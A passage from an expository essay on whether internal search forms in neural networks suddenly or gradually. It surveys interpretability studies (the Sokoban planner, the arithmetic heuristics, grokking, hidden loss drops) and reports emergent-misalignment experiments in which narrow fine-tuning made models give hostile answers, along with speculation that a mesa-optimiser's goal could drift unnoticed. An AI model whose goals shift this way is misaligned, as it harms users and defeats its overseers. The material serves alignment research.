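2. **Extending.** Other connections copy the end of a trail onto the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn, so a trail mostly turns where it can no longer go straight. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop the trail.
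3. **Valuing.** The strength of the activations along a trail also serves as its score.
4. **Pruning.** When a trail hits a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The same connections that extend trails now spread the negative number back along this one and weaken it, until another direction can grow from an earlier junction.
5. **Choosing.** At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest one wins.

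Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening. When they forced the negative activations at a wall to be positive, the network could no longer abandon the blocked route, and it planned a path through the wall. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

Unlike a textbook search program, the network has no single representation of the whole board after a sequence of moves. It instead plans for each box separately, and each layer keeps its own plan and scores. If two boxes will cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is over.

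The scores also don't include the penalty of 0.1 per move. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly finished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares left to complete on each, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour the route that connects first and most strongly, and it usually ends up with short routes because trails grow one square at a time.

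Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It has a counterpart to each of the four parts of search, though the evaluation step is the least convincing, because the trail that wins out is not always the route with the best outcome. How the network chooses between plans is also partly unexplained. Moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes which plan it picks, even when the best solution stays the same. Heuristics inside the planner appear to strengthen some trails and weaken others.

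### Which parts of the planner could help alone

Several of these mechanisms would be useful to a much cruder network. The pieces of trail next to boxes and targets would support a rule such as "if a target is just to the right of a box, push right". Extending trails backwards from the target would mark each square with the direction to push from there, which helps even if nothing extends forwards from the box. Suppression between directions would help even a network with only stored rules, because two rules can produce different moves and the network can make only one.

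Other mechanisms become useful only after earlier ones are in place, which is all that a stepwise route requires. Stopping signals need trails to stop, and the long-term channels matter only once the network plans for several boxes whose routes cross. Pruning also needs trails, but once they exist it requires little new machinery, because the connections that extend a trail also carry the negative numbers back.

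Planning depth also appears to be a matter of degree. The network's trails fade with distance, so it fails on large levels. It solves one family of zigzag levels only on grids up to 15 squares wide. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update its activations by 1.2, with no further training, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. So a modest change in existing weights makes this network plan further ahead, and gradient descent can make such a change gradually. However, with a factor of 1.4, the plan on one large level got caught in a loop.

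None of this shows the order in which the parts formed. An arch needs all its stones to stand, but builders can lay them one at a time on a wooden frame and then remove the frame. A network may similarly lose the rules that first made a part useful. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the first-layer heads lost an earlier use that would not have been visible in the finished circuit.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and similar extension connections in four more networks trained from different random starts, and the same suppression between directions in most of them. Training reliably reaches this design, but the repeated runs don't show whether it does so gradually or abruptly. Only checkpoints can show the order in which the parts formed, and Taufeeque and colleagues examined them for just one mechanism, the suppression between directions, which appeared within the first 1%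 of training.

### Networks that keep their heuristics

Heuristics may also never turn into anything else. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models relied on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and the study found no sign of the column-by-column procedure that children learn at school. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Many neurons each add a little to the probability of the correct answer, and none determines it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

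In Llama3-8B, the most closely studied model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the relevant prompts from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, so the other types could often make up for the loss. The prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. Instead, the neurons for those prompts gave the correct answer less support in total.

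Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, checking every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons already present rose gradually. At each checkpoint, those neurons accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristics contributed to accuracy, and the rest later fell out of use. The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced a different mechanism. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, so the heuristics seem to have produced most of the model's accuracy throughout.

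This is direct evidence that a useful ability can grow by accumulating rules. But Nikankin and colleagues started their analysis at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so they observed the gradual refinement of an ability the model already had. They would have missed any sudden change in the first 16% of training, when the model went from poor to good arithmetic.

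They compare their finding with one from the same year by Lin and colleagues, who examined OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that had learned from random games to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier research had shown that probes could read the state of the board from its activations, which suggested that the network might have learned a compact procedure for updating the board. Lin and colleagues found many local rules instead. One rule changes the recorded owner of three particular squares whenever a fourth is played and two of the three are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers correct it. There are 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a move legal, and neurons in three layers detected about three quarters of them almost without error. The network's top move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Lin and colleagues could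 not rule out that the network also runs a single compact algorithm.

Readers of the work objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks when examined one neuron at a time. A program that tests every square for legal moves would look the same if it ran all its tests at once. On this view, the better question is whether a short description could generate all the rules. Another reader noted that working out the board move by move can take up to 60 sequential steps, while OthelloGPT has only eight layers. The network may have used heuristics because it had too few layers for the step-by-step method. The Sokoban network reuses its layers and carries its plan forward from move to move, so it could run many more steps in sequence.

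Neither task needs search. Adding two numbers doesn't require weighing alternatives, and OthelloGPT was trained on random games, so its training did not reward preferring one legal move to another. These studies show that training can leave a large collection of rules in place as long as the rules work well enough, but not that it would do so in a task where comparing consequences clearly improves performance.

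### How heuristics might turn into search

Several researchers have argued about what happens to heuristics as a system becomes more capable, and how a planner relates to the rules that came before it. Most of these arguments are informal.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory, an account of how people come to have values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked at the time, summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In their account, a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and over time this leaves a person with many influences on their decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts.

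Their main example is a baby that likes juice. At first it has only a reflex to reach for a juice pouch it can see. Meanwhile, it learns to predict what it will see and feel, which needs no reward. Once the baby can represent a pouch that is behind it, the reward for drinking also strengthens the decision to turn round. Reward then strengthens rules such as "if this movement will bring the juice into view, do it", and these develop into a crude planner. The shards remain, and compete by favouring or opposing the plans it considers.

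On this route, search develops in steps, and each step brings some reward. Prediction, the most demanding part, develops early because it is useful for something else. As evidence, Turner and Pope offer explanations of familiar human behaviour, such as why people help a child in front of them more readily than a distant one. They do not report any training run in which a planner developed this way, and they left the consequences for AI to later work.

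Thane Ruthenis accepts much of this picture but expects a different outcome. *Value Formation* follows an agent from "a bundle of heuristics" to a mesa-optimiser of superhuman intelligence. In Ruthenis's account, the planner treats the agent's own heuristics as clues to what it is supposed to want. For example, a person camping in a forest might become alert by reflex when they hear a crunching noise at night. They work out what the reflex is for and form an explicit goal, such as not letting a predator surprise them. They can then invent precautions the reflex never covered, like watching for movement in tall grass. Repeating this process produces broader goals, and eventually the planner controls the agent. A critic sympathetic to shard theory replied that the heuristics probably create the planner to serve themselves, and saw no reason why they would lose control of it.

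Ruthenis also gives a reason why heuristics would stop being enough. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* concedes that a system can manage with heuristics for its own domain "up to a certain level of domain complexity". Beyond that level, there are too many cases to cover. Like Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, this argument predicts that search will eventually form, but not whether it will form suddenly.

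John Wentworth argues that training favours general-purpose search, a procedure that can take in many different problems and return a plan for each. He sees search and heuristics as compatible, because a good search procedure can produce its own heuristics. One way is to relax the problem by dropping some of its constraints. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps guide a search through the real maze. Planning for each Sokoban box as if the others were absent also looks like a relaxation, although it seems to be built into that network rather than invented for each level.

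Wentworth also appeals to compactness, as Hubinger and colleagues do. One critic found the point about relaxation strong but rejected the argument from compactness, at least for the way people currently train networks. The critic also thought that search has a special advantage only in recurrent networks, which can apply one step many times. A transformer needs another layer for each internal step. If the critic is right, the Sokoban planner is a poor guide to what a transformer would learn.

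Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, asked whether some general principle of Bayesian statistics makes general-purpose search tend to dominate the posterior (the probability distribution over possible solutions given the data) when the data are sequences of varying length. He left the question open.

Under that theory's scoring formula, nG + λ log n, the answer depends on how the complexity of a search procedure compares with that of the rules it would replace. Suppose that a collection of rules has a complexity λ of 30 and an average error G of 0.01, while a search procedure has a complexity of 50 and no error. The rules hold most of the probability until n reaches about 19,800 examples, and search holds most of it afterwards. If search were also simpler than the rules, it would hold most of the probability from the start. Nobody has measured how the two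 complexities compare for a realistic task.

### If search replaces the heuristics

In that example, probability moves quickly from the rules to search. A defender of the coordination argument could therefore reply that search could still take over abruptly, even if the rules accumulate gradually and a search procedure improves gradually alongside them.

A small model helps to test this. Suppose that a network gives search a share g of its decisions and leaves the rest to its rules, and that search earns a more reward per decision than the rules do. If one weight sets the share through a standard S-shaped (logistic) function, gradient descent changes the share at the rate

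dg/dt = a g²(1 − g)².

Moving from 10% to 90% then takes about 26.6/a units of time, which is 1,330 units if the advantage a is 0.02 and 133 if it is 0.2. The takeover is fast only if search is already much better than the rules when it happens.

The model also suggests a difficulty for the stepwise route, which is that training could switch search off before it works well. A new search procedure will probably be worse than well-practised rules, in which case a is negative and training reduces search's share of decisions. With a smaller share, search causes fewer errors, so training puts less pressure on it to improve.

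This is much less of a problem if the network can use search in some situations and rules in others. Where the rules do no better than chance, even poor search is an improvement. Suppose there are 50 kinds of Sokoban level, on which the rules succeed 50%, 51%, 52% and so on up to 99% of the time, and search starts at 50% on all of them and gains one percentage point every 1,000 training steps. Search then overtakes the rules on one more kind of level every 1,000 steps, so it replaces them gradually. If the rules instead succeed 90% of the time on every kind of level, the network keeps relying on them for 40,000 steps, and then search overtakes them everywhere at once. Even then, the change begins slowly, because the advantage of search starts from zero. Search also needs another source of training, such as a role in forecasting reward, to improve for that long before the network uses it to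 choose moves.

An abrupt replacement is therefore possible, but it requires rules that are about equally good everywhere, or a network that cannot detect where they fail. In the Sokoban network, heuristics still seem to influence the choice between plans, which suggests that there may be no replacement at all. If search did improve in the background and then suddenly take over, the jump would mark when it began to control behaviour, and stopping training at that point would leave a network that already contained a working search procedure.

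## How search could form through many small changes, or by reusing existing parts

Even if a network learns each part of a search procedure suddenly, its loss curve can look smooth. Nanda and Lieberum conjectured that a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small jumps. Some of those jumps might come from learning the parts of search.

### A hundred drops that look like a slope

In a hypothetical training run of 100,000 steps, the loss falls through 100 S-shaped (sigmoid) drops, spaced 1,000 steps apart. Each drop contributes 1% of the total fall and takes 200 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete. That is 0.2% of the run, so every drop is a developmental transition.

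Together they form a very fine staircase, which never strays from a straight line by more than about 0.3% of the total fall. Now add measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the total fall. A single drop is then half the size of the typical error. To find it, a researcher would have to average m measurements before the drop and m after it, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

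2% × √(2/m).

For the drop to be three times this error, m must be 72, which takes about 7,200 measurements over the whole run. With one measurement every 100 training steps, the run has only ten measurements for each drop, and the drop is about 1.1 times the error.

If each drop takes 2,000 training steps instead of 200, it still takes up only 2% of the run, but neighbouring drops overlap. The slope of the total then varies by less than 0.5%, so the total would look like a straight line even if measured without noise.

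Looking at the right examples can help more than taking extra measurements. Suppose each drop comes from a different 1% of the test examples. On those examples, the entire fall happens in one drop, so the drop is 100 times as large as in the average over all examples. Using a hundredth as many examples makes the noise ten times as large, if the errors on different examples are independent. A drop that was half the size of the noise therefore becomes five times its size. But it is hard to know which examples to look at before knowing what the network is about to learn.

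### The quantization model

Real loss curves are rarely straight. They usually follow a power law, falling quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how separate drops could add up to this shape. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. What a network has to learn divides into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. The network either has a given quantum or lacks it.
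2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The usefulness of the quanta follows a power law. The kth quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up those cases gives a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it helps, the nth quantum takes n^(α+1) times as long as the first. After S training steps, the remaining loss is therefore proportional to

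S^(−α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4, the 100th quantum takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first, and halving the remaining loss takes about 11 times as much training.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 sparse parity problems, each with three secret positions among 100 bits, and made some problems much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this effect in a similar experiment with 64 problems. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median fall on a single problem.

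Minniti and colleagues also built tasks out of two parities, one private to the task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 1 unless both parities were 1. A network that knows only one parity can determine the answer half of the time, because the answer is 1 whenever that parity is 0. In the example they highlight, the loss fell to an intermediate level when the network learned the private parity, stayed there, and fell again when it learned the shared one. So whether learning one part lowers the loss depends on how the task combines the parts. If the task had added the same two parities modulo 2, as an ordinary parity task does, learning only one of them would not have lowered the loss.

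The mix of training data also affected the order of learning. In tasks with two levels, the network learned the simpler function first when questions about the simpler and composite functions were almost equally common. When questions about the composite function were five times as common, the network mostly learned that function first, apparently by a direct shortcut. A network might likewise learn to predict planned behaviour before it learns the parts of planning, if the training data contain enough examples of it.

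Evidence from language is harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss fell suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in the second group depend on several quanta, as some inherited traits depend on several genes. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough hidden drops can add up to any gradual curve. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest", and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The sudden falls could also be noise, since they had only one model of each size.

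In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later looked for the drops during training itself. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual test tokens along the way. They fitted one sigmoid to each token's loss, and the sum of the fitted curves very closely matched the real loss curve. The drops had similar shapes. When the researchers gave every token the same average drop and kept only the differences in timing, they could still reproduce how fast the total loss fell. The pattern also held when they varied the amount of data and the size of the model, in a project of more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

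The timing seems to depend on the tokens themselves, because the loss on a given token tended to fall at about the same point in runs from different random starts. Wang and colleagues also increased the share of training text whose tokens were due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the test loss then fell 11% faster.

The fits are weaker evidence that the drops are abrupt. A sigmoid can be wide or narrow, so it can fit a slow decline as well as a jump, and fitting one to each token assumes that each token has one main drop. Wang and colleagues treat the sigmoid as a convenient way to locate that drop, not as a law of learning. A drop on one token also does not identify a mechanism, because the network may have combined several skills to predict that token.

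*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises other objections to the quantization model. Researchers can identify quanta only after training, and these often don't correspond to skills a person can recognise. The paper also objects that the model typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up, and leaves out how one skill depends on another. According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, the model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

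Smooth power laws can also arise without any discrete steps. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. In the paper's toy model, a network with strong superposition represents all the features at once, and its errors come from the overlaps. Widening the network reduces the overlaps, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. Four families of open language models fitted this prediction. This result is about network size, but *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to training time in a simplified model, where the mixing of features shapes a continuous power law.

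A smooth loss curve therefore can't show whether training involved thousands of hidden jumps or none. Search is also unlike the cases where researchers have seen jumps most clearly. Minniti and colleagues note that a network may acquire each parity in one coordinated change, but that it is unclear how far this extends to complex skills that develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Search could easily be such a skill.

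### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

To find out whether a particular smooth curve hides any jumps, researchers have to take the loss apart. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this first by example and then by direction in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight in the network. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the loss on every test example separately. Examples whose losses fall at the same time may depend on the same skill. However, one example may need several skills, and the network may learn two skills at the same time.
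2. Choose a set of directions in parameter space. At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions they have already chosen.
3. Divide each change in an example's loss among these directions. A direction's share is roughly the slope of the example's loss along it, multiplied by how far the network moved along it between two checkpoints. For instance, if the slope is 0.5 and the network moved by −0.2, this movement changed the loss by about −0.1. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding up the shares over time gives each example one curve for each direction.
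4. Discard the directions along which the average loss rises over training, because they probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, also discard the examples whose loss rises along it.
5. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes. An example can belong to one group in one direction and a different group in another, which allows for several skills.

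Their first test used a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer counted as an example. Some digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, and the researchers checked whether any group consisted mainly of such digits. They also counted the groups whose main change came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss curve had flattened. They compared several ways of dividing the loss:

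| Curves that they grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with their main change after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss on each example | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss divided among random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss divided among high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

Grouping the whole loss curves separated the digits by position but didn't reveal carrying. The full method found a group that was 97% carries and included about three quarters of the relevant carries. Random directions also revealed carrying fairly well but produced hardly any late changes, so the number of hidden breakthroughs found depends heavily on which directions the researchers choose.

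Their definition of a breakthrough also doesn't require an abrupt change. They date it to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle the change. The groups in the 36% therefore changed late, but some of them may have changed gradually.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter transformer trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after step 4, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Along the direction for that second group, the curves of similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. Movement that helped with one kind of phrase tended to hurt the other, so the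 changes partly cancel out in the average loss.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested only small models. Calculating the curvature takes a lot of computation, and the method needs frequent checkpoints, which may be impractical for large models. A single direction may also mix several concepts. The carrying result is still useful because the researchers already knew what carrying was and could confirm that the method had found it. Nobody has reported a similar test on a network known to perform search. Even if the method grouped together the examples that depend on search, a researcher would still have to work out what they had in common.

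### Suppressing a structure in BERT

Training can also produce one large drop in the loss in some conditions and several smaller ones in others. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found signs of this in BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical connections, a pattern Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure. In "she wrote long letters", for example, one head might link "letters" to "long" and another to "wrote".

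In three normal training runs, the structure appeared within a brief window, during a steep drop in the loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the structure, but across 25 finished BERT models, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar.

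They therefore intervened in training. They added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically connected words, or rewarded it when they reversed the sign. After 100,000 steps, they got these results:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
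| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the grammatical breakthrough did not occur. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the grammatical ability depends on the structure, or on something closely tied to it. Brief suppression slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. After longer suppression, the models never developed the structure in the usual sudden way, even after the penalty that suppressed it was removed.

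The suppressed models still learned. Their loss began to drop at about 6,000 steps, earlier than the main drop in the normal models, and then declined much more gradually. They seem to have learned another strategy, which relied more on distant words and less on neighbouring ones.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the models predicted a hidden word from short stretches of surrounding text of different lengths. In the normal models, predictions improved suddenly for every length at the same time. In the suppressed models, the sudden improvements came one after another, from the longest stretches to the shortest. The overall loss looked smooth during this period, apparently because several smaller drops had replaced the one large drop.

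Chen and colleagues caution that they saved fewer checkpoints later in training, when the drop in the normal models happened. The breakthroughs for different lengths may have come one after another in those models too, but too close together for the checkpoints to separate them. The experiment is firm evidence that a smooth loss can hide successive breakthroughs in the suppressed models, but weaker evidence that the normal models had only one breakthrough.

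If the contrast is real, the same architecture can learn the same text through one visible drop or a series of less visible ones, depending on which mechanism is available to it. If developers penalised a recognisable form of planning during training, the network might then learn a substitute that forms less visibly. In BERT, however, the less visible substitute was worse at grammar.

### How small a transition researchers can detect

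Hidden transitions, if common, would add to a worry in the developmental interpretability agenda that there will be too many transitions for anyone to pick out the important ones. Daniel Murfet doubts this will happen and expects transitions to vary widely in scale. He puts the formation of induction heads, which changes how the whole network computes, at the large end. At the small end is a network putting features into superposition, which researchers have shown to be a transition in toy models.

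Small transitions are hard to detect, so Murfet expects researchers to find the large ones first and smaller ones as their methods improve. He compares this to physics, where studying smaller distances requires higher energies and more sophisticated instruments. On this view, small transitions will not overwhelm researchers, because their instruments will not detect most of them.

By the same reasoning, he says the approach could fail if there is a wide gap below the large, obvious transitions and all the transitions that matter for alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) lie below that gap. Finding them would then take a lot of computing power, very sophisticated tools, or both. He thinks the major open problem is how small a transition researchers can find with reasonable resources.

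Search could well form without a noticeable drop in the average loss. If a language model used a planning procedure on one token in 10,000 and halved the loss on those tokens, the average loss would fall by only about 0.005%, assuming that the tokens were of average difficulty. The procedure could still have large consequences if important decisions depended on those tokens.

### Reusing a search that already exists

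A network might first acquire search for a purpose other than the one it eventually serves, although the argument so far has assumed otherwise. For example, a network trained to predict text might learn to search because text contains many records of people planning, such as chess games, military histories and arguments about which road to take. To predict a strong chess player's next move, the network could generate plausible moves, work out where each one leads, and estimate which of them the player would prefer. This would be internal search that evaluates moves by the player's goals, although the network would use the result only to predict text.

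A particular predictor may not work this way, because heuristics might predict the moves well enough, as they seem to for legal moves in OthelloGPT. But if the network does contain a search procedure, a small change later in training could change what the search is used for without adding any new mechanism.

John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search" shows how this might work. He expects training to favour a general-purpose search procedure that takes its goal as an input. He suggests that researchers could align an AI system by finding where the network represents that goal and replacing it with one they choose, while leaving the rest of the procedure alone. This requires the search procedure to be separable from its goal, and the network to have an internal concept that matches the goal the researchers want.

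Further training might also change the goal, as in the example of the maze agent and the red doors, possibly to one nobody intended. The coordination argument gives no reason to expect a long plateau before such a change, because the parts already exist. Someone watching only for a planner to form would have to look much earlier, when the network was learning to predict people.

A change of goal could look abrupt or gradual from the outside. Let the evaluation step give each plan a score of

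(1 − m) × (score for the old goal) + m × (score for the new goal),

and let training raise m steadily from 0 to 1. In one situation, plan A beats plan B by 3 points on the old goal and loses by 1 point on the new one. The network switches from A to B when m passes 0.75. If every situation has the same margins, the network's behaviour changes everywhere at that moment, even though its weights change at a steady rate. If the margins vary so that the switching points lie evenly between 0 and 1, the behaviour changes gradually.

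### Sudden changes in apparent goals

Experiments on emergent misalignment offer some evidence about how quickly apparent goals change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had finished their main training and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small dataset of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

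Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In one version, they froze the original weights and trained only a tiny adapter that could add only one direction to the network's activations. This made the change simple enough to follow during fine-tuning. They report that the direction turned sharply over a short stretch of training, with a corresponding transition in the model's behaviour.

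The two changes need not happen at exactly the same time. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, also in 2025, found that the behaviour changed later in fine-tuning than a peak in the size of the gradient would suggest.

The small size of the adapter suggests that fine-tuning mostly reused what the models already contained. A single added direction has little room for a new set of abilities, but it can change which existing ones the model uses. Researchers at OpenAI found further evidence for this in 2025 when they identified features in a model's activations that correspond to misaligned personas, one of which strongly controlled the effect. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's normal behaviour.

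These studies do not demonstrate internal search. The researchers judged the models' answers and looked for directions that influenced those answers, but a persona that makes hostile answers more likely could produce the same behaviour through heuristics alone. The experiments are evidence that a model's apparent goals can change abruptly with very little training, but it is still unknown whether the goal of an internal search would change the same way.

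## How the choice of measurement makes learning look smooth or abrupt

Arnold and Lörch could have dated the change in their fine-tuned models by the peak in the gradient or by the later shift in behaviour, and neither date would be wrong. Whether a change looks like a jump depends on the quantity measured, the timing of the measurements and the data used. The same network can therefore change abruptly by one measure and gradually by another over the same stretch of training.

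### Three phases beneath one jump

The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but abruptly starts to get new examples right only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100% at around 10,000 epochs.

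They then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by adding the angles. More precisely, it converts each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies, and combines these with standard trigonometric identities. The score for a candidate answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would not be enough, because at k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35, however, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. With equal weights, it gets a total of about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by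 70%.

This knowledge allowed them to design two progress measures, quantities that track the formation of a mechanism more finely than loss or accuracy does. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are missing. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method. Together they divide training into three phases:

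| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built its circuit over about 8,000 epochs, and test accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive both changes, because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

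These measures would have given little warning of the jump, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Restricted loss is also not perfectly smooth, since its curve bends when grokking begins. Memorisation doesn't explain every sharp drop. With enough training data, the gap between the training and test losses disappeared, but both still fell sharply partway through training.

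### Parts that form while the loss is flat

In grokking, the training loss had already fallen by the time the circuit formed. A network can also make progress before any loss falls much, as the networks learning sparse parity did during their plateau. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for recognisable parts of an algorithm during such a period.

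Researchers trained 18,544 transformers on ten textbook problems, including binary addition and multiplication, several graph problems, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Each network went through its training data only once, so it could not rely on memorising examples. In six of the tasks, the best achievable loss stayed flat or fell slowly as computing power increased, then dropped rapidly. Individual training runs contained similar drops.

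Because the algorithms are standard, Naidu and colleagues could list the intermediate results that a network might need. For addition, one such result is the carry. For breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point, one is the queue of nodes found but not yet explored. Despite its name, breadth-first search is not internal search, because it follows a fixed order and does not compare outcomes. The researchers trained probes for these results on 10,000 examples, at every layer and position, and compared them with probes on networks with random weights.

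The probes could read several of the results before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features". Other features, such as the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number, became readable only during or after the drop.

To test whether the networks used the quiet features, the researchers shifted the activations just far enough that a probe could no longer tell whether the feature was present. They then compared the damage with the effect of removing a random direction:

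| Task and input size | Feature removed | Extra change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
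| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | Queue | −43.6 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

Most of these features clearly matter to a network that can do the task, but the results for the first number are erratic, which may mean that networks for different input sizes solve addition differently. It is also unclear whether the networks kept the early versions of their features, because many of the probes became less accurate again after the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations.

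They suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting some of the carries right doesn't prevent errors in the answer. This is the coordination argument again, but the transition is easier to anticipate in these networks than in the product model, because some parts were already readable while the loss was flat. If search forms in the same way, its parts could be present well before the loss falls, and a researcher who knew what to probe for could find them.

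### Jumps that come from the scoring

A measurement can also show a jump where a network has improved steadily, as in the example of plans with 20 steps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this objection to the claim that language models suddenly gain "emergent abilities" at a certain size. Their argument is about models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

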